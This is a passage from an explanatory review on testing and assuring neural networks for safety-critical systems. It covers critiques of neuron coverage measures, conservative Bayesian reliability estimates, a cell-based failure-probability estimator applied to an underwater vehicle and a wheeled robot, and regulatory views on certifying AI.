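Part of this result may come from the method. An attack with a second objective has less freedom to pursue the first, and the average success rate fell from 65% without the coverage objective to 35% at its heaviest weighting. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against using neuron coverage as a target when generating tests, but weaker evidence about test sets that people collect in the usual way. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against using coverage as a target, but say explicitly that they do not call the measure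 useless.

Both studies rely mainly on adversarial inputs, which reveal only one kind of failure. Harel-Canada and colleagues also point to research in which ordinary code coverage correlated poorly with finding defects. This is a weak defence of neuron coverage, which lacks code coverage's other benefit of having gaps that engineers can interpret.

### A more refined measure and its critics

Yuan and colleagues accepted that existing measures had little correlation with the quality of a test set and proposed a new one, Neural Coverage (NLC), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021). NLC measures how widely each neuron's output varies over the tests and how strongly the neurons in a layer vary together, then adds up the results for all layers. It has no threshold. Yuan and colleagues report that NLC correlates significantly with the diversity of a test set, for both images and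 text, and that using it to guide changes to test inputs exposes more varied errors.

At ICSE, a leading software engineering conference, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argued in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that NLC lacks basic properties of a coverage measure. One is that adding tests should never reduce coverage. But if two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100, and two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues had dealt with this by ignoring any test that would lower the score, which makes the score depend on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest.

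NLC also has no maximum, so a developer cannot use it to decide when to stop testing. It is meant to reflect every layer, but the last layer accounted for over 89% of the total in every case Kim and colleagues examined.

They also dispute Yuan and colleagues' validation of NLC, which partly relied on assuming that some test sets deserved higher coverage than others. One set assumed to deserve lower coverage consisted of images with small alterations that had not changed the network's answers. Kim and colleagues tried a set of this kind on 101 deliberately faulty networks, and it exposed 46 of them, while the ordinary test set exposed 44. The difference is too small to show that the altered images are better, but it does not support the assumption that they are worse.

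The older measures avoid falling scores by counting discrete targets, which stay covered once a test reaches them. To create these targets, they divide a continuous range of outputs at points that have no known connection with the network's task. Kim and colleagues think a continuous measure with the right properties may be possible, and recommend judging any candidate using real or injected faults.

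### What the measures are still good for

Ashmore and Banks see five other uses for coverage measures. Developers could use them to:

- decide whether more training data would be worth collecting;
- compare the training data with the independent verification data from the network's perspective;
- generate inputs that would usefully extend the training data;
- choose the better-covered of two networks that perform about equally well;
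- monitor a network in use by comparing its activations with a benchmark.

The three uses that concern data have the best support, because coverage seems to track diversity. For example, the developers of the landing detector could check whether their synthetic landings activate the network in ways that the recorded ones do not. This would not show that the synthetic landings are realistic. A diverse test set would not by itself give the network's failure probability either, because that also depends on how often each kind of input occurs in use.

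Choosing the network with higher coverage looks more doubtful. In the experiments by Harel-Canada and colleagues, the five-layer digit network had 61% coverage at a threshold of 0.2, and the ten-layer one had 17%. The ten-layer network has nearly seven times as many neurons, so choosing by coverage could favour small networks regardless of their safety.

The evidence most relevant to monitoring concerns "surprise" measures, which compare a network's activations on a new input with those on its training data. Chen and colleagues found that one of these measures correlated at least moderately with the share of adversarial inputs for five of the nine pairings they studied, a far better result than the neuron measures achieved. A monitor based on this measure might catch some silent failures, but the measure did poorly on the more complex image datasets, and its users have to choose a layer and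 an upper limit without guidance. When Chen and colleagues lowered the limit to exclude the most surprising tenth of inputs, most of the correlations they rechecked became negative.

The most recent large test, *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, October 2026), applied seven coverage measures to transformer language models, the type behind current chatbots, although the largest model listed has only 7 billion parameters. Inputs that caused errors added just 0.32% more coverage than harmless noisy ones. Coverage tracked the spread of the inputs in 26 of 33 configurations and the balance between categories in 30. Using coverage to guide test generation produced slightly more adversarial inputs, though the paper gives the increase as 4.56% in one place and 3.35% in another. Ren and colleagues recommend coverage only as a complement to other methods, and only where the benefit justifies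 the computation.

Some researchers have instead gone back to testing against requirements. Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025), in *RBT4DNN*, describe requirements-based testing of neural networks as largely unexplored and propose a method for it. *Fuzzing the brain* (2025), a study of models that control electrical stimulation of the nervous system, includes neuron coverage only as a historical reference, describing it as "not aligned with safety outcomes". One of its own measures is how thoroughly the tests explore the range of each safety limit. A gap in this coverage has a clear meaning because engineers can write the limits as inequalities on the model's output.

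## Estimating how often a neural network will fail: the underwater vehicle study

In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) centre the safety case on how often a network will be wrong in service, which engineers cannot work out from even a good coverage figure. They express this frequency as a failure probability, the chance that the network will mishandle the next input it receives in use.

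A network's chance of failure depends on the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the inputs the system will receive. Suppose a detector misreads 1 road sign in 100 in fog and 1 in 10,000 in clear weather. If 1% of the signs are in fog, it fails about once in 5,000 signs. If 20% are in fog, the same detector fails about once in 480.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge a long controversy over using probabilities for conventional software, but think probabilities suit machine learning, where the uncertainty is inherent. How reliable a network has to be depends on the system around it. A backup channel allows a less reliable network, but engineers can't simply multiply the two channels' failure probabilities to get the probability for the whole system, because an input that is hard for one channel is often hard for the other.

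### Conservative Bayesian inference

A system good enough for critical use will rarely fail in testing, so most of the evidence is a run of successes. Bayesian inference can use that evidence to predict how often the system will fail, but the assessor must normally specify a complete prior distribution, meaning how likely they considered each possible failure probability before testing. Few assessors have beliefs that detailed. Using a convenient default, such as treating all values as equally likely, adds assumptions they never made, and Zhao and colleagues warn that the resulting prediction can be dangerously optimistic.

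Conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, requires much less from the assessor, who states only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000. Many prior distributions fit that belief, and the method uses the one that gives the worst prediction after taking the test results into account.

Suppose the network then handles 1,000 inputs without a failure, and the assessor wants to know the chance that it will also handle the next 1,000. The worst prior puts the whole 90% on a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the least favourable value consistent with the assessor's belief. A network with that failure rate has a 0.905 chance of handling any 1,000 inputs without a failure.

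The other 10% can go anywhere above 1 in 10,000, and the worst place is not at the top. A network that always failed could not have produced 1,000 successes, so the evidence would rule it out. The most damaging value is about 0.00082, which is bad enough to threaten the next 1,000 inputs but still leaves a 0.44 chance of surviving the first 1,000. The calculation is then:

- chance of 1,000 successes: 0.9 × 0.905 + 0.1 × 0.44 = 0.858
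- chance of 2,000 successes: 0.9 × 0.905² + 0.1 × 0.44² = 0.756
- chance of the second 1,000, given the first: 0.756 / 0.858 = 0.88

After 10,000 successes instead of 1,000, the network's worst case would rise only to 0.90. It could never exceed 0.905, because the stated belief is only that the failure rate is 1 in 10,000 or lower. The initial confidence makes more difference. An assessor who started with 50% confidence would get only 0.75 from the same 1,000 successes.

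Zhao and colleagues show how the initial belief could come from evidence of robustness. Every possible input can be pictured as a point on a line. Around each training example, a verification tool proves that the network's answer stays the same for some distance on either side. If real inputs fall evenly along the line and those answers are right, the network can fail only in the gaps between these stretches, so the share of the line in the gaps is an upper limit on the failure probability. But the tool may be faulty, or a nearby input may really belong to another class, so the assessor has to lower their confidence in that limit below 100% to account for those doubts. Zhao and colleagues say that quantifying the doubts rigorously is an open challenge, and they expect to need expert judgement. The method is conservative in every respect except this initial belief.

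Sometimes there will be too little evidence to support a system's intended use. Zhao and colleagues think the system can still go into service, with the operator holding the risk and minimising it by restricting use. The operator may relax the restrictions as confidence grows. This resembles the 2019 suggestion of keeping an aircraft out of weather missing from its training data. But relaxing a restriction changes the operational profile, so the operator can't simply carry over the accumulated confidence. For example, a thousand landings in calm air are poor evidence about landing in a crosswind. Zhao and colleagues list changes to the profile as a major challenge, and cite a 2017 method by Bishop and Andrey Povyakalo as a possible conservative way to handle them.

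### Adding up the cells

The 2020 framework left open how to estimate a failure probability for a particular network. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, proposed an estimator, with Banks again among the authors. They divide the space of possible inputs into small cells. For each cell i they estimate Opᵢ, the share of real use that falls in it, and λᵢ, the network's error rate inside it. The failure probability is the sum of the products:

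λ = Σ Opᵢλᵢ

They estimate the shares by smoothing the collected data into a continuous density, so a cell close to many data points gets a large share even if it contains none. They estimate each cell's error rate by generating random inputs inside the cell, running the network on them and counting the wrong answers.

These random inputs are unlabelled, so the authors have to infer the right answers. They rely on a 2020 finding by Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues that, in the real image datasets they studied, images of different classes lie at least some minimum distance apart. If the cells are small enough, every input in a cell should have the same true label, so one labelled example is enough to determine it. If a cell has no labelled example, the authors treat the network's majority answer there as the truth. If a cell contains examples of two classes, they cautiously count every answer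 in it as wrong.

This definition of robustness is stricter than usual. A classifier that labelled every input "dog" would be perfectly robust in the usual sense but useless, so the estimator counts stable predictions only when they match the correct label.

The main demonstration uses a challenge from Siemens Mobility in which a network classifies points in a unit square. Points with different labels were at least 0.004013 apart, so the authors made the cells 0.004 wide, giving a 250 × 250 grid. They also tried two other sets of points and two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs).

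| Data | Test error | Plain average of cell error rates | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens points | 0.0180 | 0.002982 | 0.004891 |
| Sparse points | 0.0800 | 0.008025 | 0.008290 |
| Dense points | 0.0079 | 0.004739 | 0.005249 |
| MNIST | 0.0235 | 0.106615 | 0.036517 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0853 | 0.238138 | 0.234419 |

The weighting raises the estimate for the Siemens points above the plain average, as it should, because errors cluster near the boundary between the classes, where much of the use also occurs.

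The comparison with test error is harder to explain. The method assumes that the data is a fair sample of real use. If that also holds for the test points, the test error already estimates the same failure probability, yet it is nearly four times the method's estimate for the Siemens points and nearly ten times for the sparse ones. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to the networks' robustness. Empty cells are another likely cause. If a network is wrong throughout an empty cell, the method treats its wrong answer as correct and gives the cell an error rate of zero. Sparse data leaves more cells empty, and the gap is widest for the sparse points and narrowest for the dense ones.

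For the Siemens points, the paper gives an upper bound of 0.004899 at 97.5% confidence and a "variance" of 0.000004. These figures agree only if the "variance" is a standard deviation, since 0.004891 + 1.96 × 0.000004 = 0.004899. If it were a variance, the bound would be about 0.0088.

### From the vehicle's hazards to its classifier

In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021, final version 2022), Dong, Huang, Banks and colleagues extended the estimator to larger images and connected it to the safety of a whole robot. Their main case study, which Dstl supported, is an autonomous underwater vehicle that inspects assets such as pipelines and wind farm cables, keeps a safe distance from them and docks itself.

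The team simulated a BlueROV2, a vehicle with eight thrusters, in a model of a laboratory wave tank. The object-detection network YOLOv3 had to recognise six objects in the tank: a docking cage, a floating ball, an oil barrel, a pipe and two kinds of gas container. The team collected the network's training data in a larger simulated pool to keep the network from overfitting to the tank.

They began with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which engineers take each flow of information in a system and ask what would happen if it were late, missing or wrong. In the flow from object detection to path planning, a misclassification could produce a wrong value, which could lead to erratic navigation, an unsafe distance, a collision or a failed inspection. The proposed mitigations included acoustic guidance, keeping the maximum safe distance when uncertain, and setting a minimum reliability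 for the classifier on critical objects.

To find that minimum, the authors traced the chain of events from a misclassification to the loss of safe distance and made it one branch of a fault tree. A fault tree connects component failures to an accident through logic gates such as AND and OR. Suppose an accident required both a misclassification and an independent sonar failure, and the sonar failed one time in 100. If the tolerable risk of the accident were 1 in 100,000, the classifier could be wrong one time in 1,000.

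The study never reaches a figure for the tolerable risk at the top of the tree, so the classifier has no target to meet. Dong and colleagues suggest judging the vehicle against human divers and remote operators, and they urge the industry to collect data on how these people perform, because historical data may be lacking.

They could still estimate the classifier's failure probability. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values in an input, and each image has 256 × 256 pixels in three colours. They therefore used another network to compress each image to eight numbers, and estimated the operational profile from those. They then tested a random sample of small neighbourhoods around images in the data and averaged the error rates, weighted by the profile.

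This shortcut seems to count frequency twice. If pipes are nine times as common as barrels in data that represents real use, random sampling already picks about nine times as many pipes. Weighting each sample by how common its object type is increases the pipes' influence again. An unweighted average would be the more natural estimate here. If the data does not represent real use, weights are necessary, but they have to come from another source.

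The study compared two versions of the detector. One had ordinary training and the other had adversarial training, in which developers alter the training images to fool the network and then train it on the altered images. Adversarial training reduced the estimated overall failure probability, but it also reduced mean average precision, a score out of 1 that reflects both missed and false detections, from 0.917 to 0.854 on the test images. The scores for five of the six objects fell by less than 0.06, but the score for the docking cage, the one object the vehicle needs to recognise for docking, fell from 0.911 to 0.715.

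The estimate also covers only part of the detector's job. The authors removed images containing more than one kind of object, and left three tasks for future work: locating objects, detecting them in time and tracking them.

### When robustness costs too much accuracy

The same trade-off was worse on a physical robot, a wheeled Jackal that had to recognise five traffic signs. Dong and colleagues write that adversarial training cut mean average precision from 0.98 to nearly 0.81, which are the figures for the training images. On the test images, it fell from 0.988 to 0.801. Average precision hardly changed for the cross sign but dropped from 0.990 to 0.520 for the one-way sign.

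This time the estimated failure probability did not show the same benefit, and the authors warn that adversarial training may harm reliability if it reduces accuracy too much. They describe reliability as "generalisability × robustness". This is a rule of thumb rather than a formula, but it explains why robustness alone is weak evidence of safety. A network may give the same wrong answer before and after small changes to an image.

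### The assumptions and the authors' replies

The estimator needs data that represents real use, but developers often collect training data evenly across classes so that the network also learns the rare ones. Dong and colleagues reply that engineers can reweight the data, add simulated examples, or update the profile during operation, and that the data for this needs no manual labels. This is an advantage because labelling is expensive, but it helps less with a new military system that has no history of use, or against an enemy who chooses inputs because they are unusual.

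Assuming one true label per cell requires knowing the minimum distance between classes. The authors estimate this distance from the closest pair of differently labelled points in their data, and more data can only lower the estimate. In the Siemens example, the cells were just 0.000013 narrower than the estimate. The authors would keep monitoring the distance and redraw the cells if it changed significantly. They also concede that trusting the network's majority answer in empty cells is a strong assumption where the network performs very badly, and they suggest paying people to label such regions.

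Dong and colleagues defend treating the estimates as independent mainly on the grounds that it simplifies the mathematics. They admit that independence is hard to justify in practice, but note that similar reliability models also assume it, and hope that a Bayesian version could relax the assumption. The assumption matters most for the upper bound. Independent errors largely cancel out across 62,500 cells, but errors with a shared cause, such as a poorly fitted profile, can all go in the same direction. A bound only 0.000008 above the estimate is therefore hard to believe.

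Conservative Bayesian inference assumes a fixed network, an unchanging environment and independent successive inputs. Zhao and colleagues cite an extension for systems that change, and report a belief that dependence between inputs has a negligible effect when failures are rare, though they want more study of it. The effect could be large for a camera. YOLOv3 can process up to 100 images a second, so 1,000 successes might come from ten seconds of viewing the same pipe. An assessor would have to count separate encounters with objects instead of images, so collecting the evidence would take far longer.

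Dong and colleagues doubt that any other method achieves the same rigour with weaker assumptions. Even if they are right, a developer still has to show that the assumptions hold for a particular system.

### Language models and nuclear regulation

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies some of these ideas to language models. Zhao is a co-author, but Banks is not. The paper replaces the small cells with kinds of task, such as coding and reading comprehension, and weights the success rate on each by how often users ask for it. Instead of choosing one prior, the assessor can give ranges, and the method reports the whole band of results that those ranges allow.

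One example in the paper shows how much the operational profile can matter. GPT-4o scored 0.909 on one reading test and 0.552 on another. Weighting those scores gives a success rate of 0.87 if 10% of the work resembles the harder test, and 0.59 if 90% does. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same change lowers the rate only from 0.89 to 0.85. GPT-4o ranks second overall in other plots in the paper, which is difficult to reconcile with its low score here, so the example is better evidence about weighting than about GPT-4o.

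The team also tested the method on synthetic data with a known success rate of 0.586. With small samples, using the correct profile reduced the error from 0.011–0.015 to 0.004–0.012. The large-sample results are unusable as printed, because the method's median estimates with the correct profile lie outside its own 90% interval.

The method treats tasks as independent, which is reasonable if each starts in a fresh session. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say that long conversations and agents need fundamentally different models, because their later steps depend on earlier ones through memory or tools.

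It is unclear whether regulators will accept such numbers. Standards already use failure probabilities for conventional systems such as nuclear shutdown equipment, but Dong and colleagues found no commonly accepted way to certify systems that learn. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation has since commissioned advice on AI from the consultancy Adelard. The resulting report, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), is not a ruling by the regulator.

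Adelard agrees that it is practical to treat a network's failures as random, because nobody can list in advance the inputs that cause them. But it considers testing alone very unlikely to give enough confidence, since a network's output can change unexpectedly between one tested input and the next. The cell-based estimator partly addresses this by testing around each example, though for images it covers only a sample of these neighbourhoods. If developers retrain the network to correct an error, they have to repeat all the testing, and its record of failure-free use loses much of its value.

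Adelard concludes that it is "currently infeasible" for an AI component to achieve the same reliability as conventional software. An operator could still justify using AI at a nuclear site if the benefits outweighed the added risk and the rest of the system could tolerate or catch the errors. A modest claim about the network's failure probability might support such a case, but a claim of 1 in 10,000 for the network alone would probably meet much more resistance.
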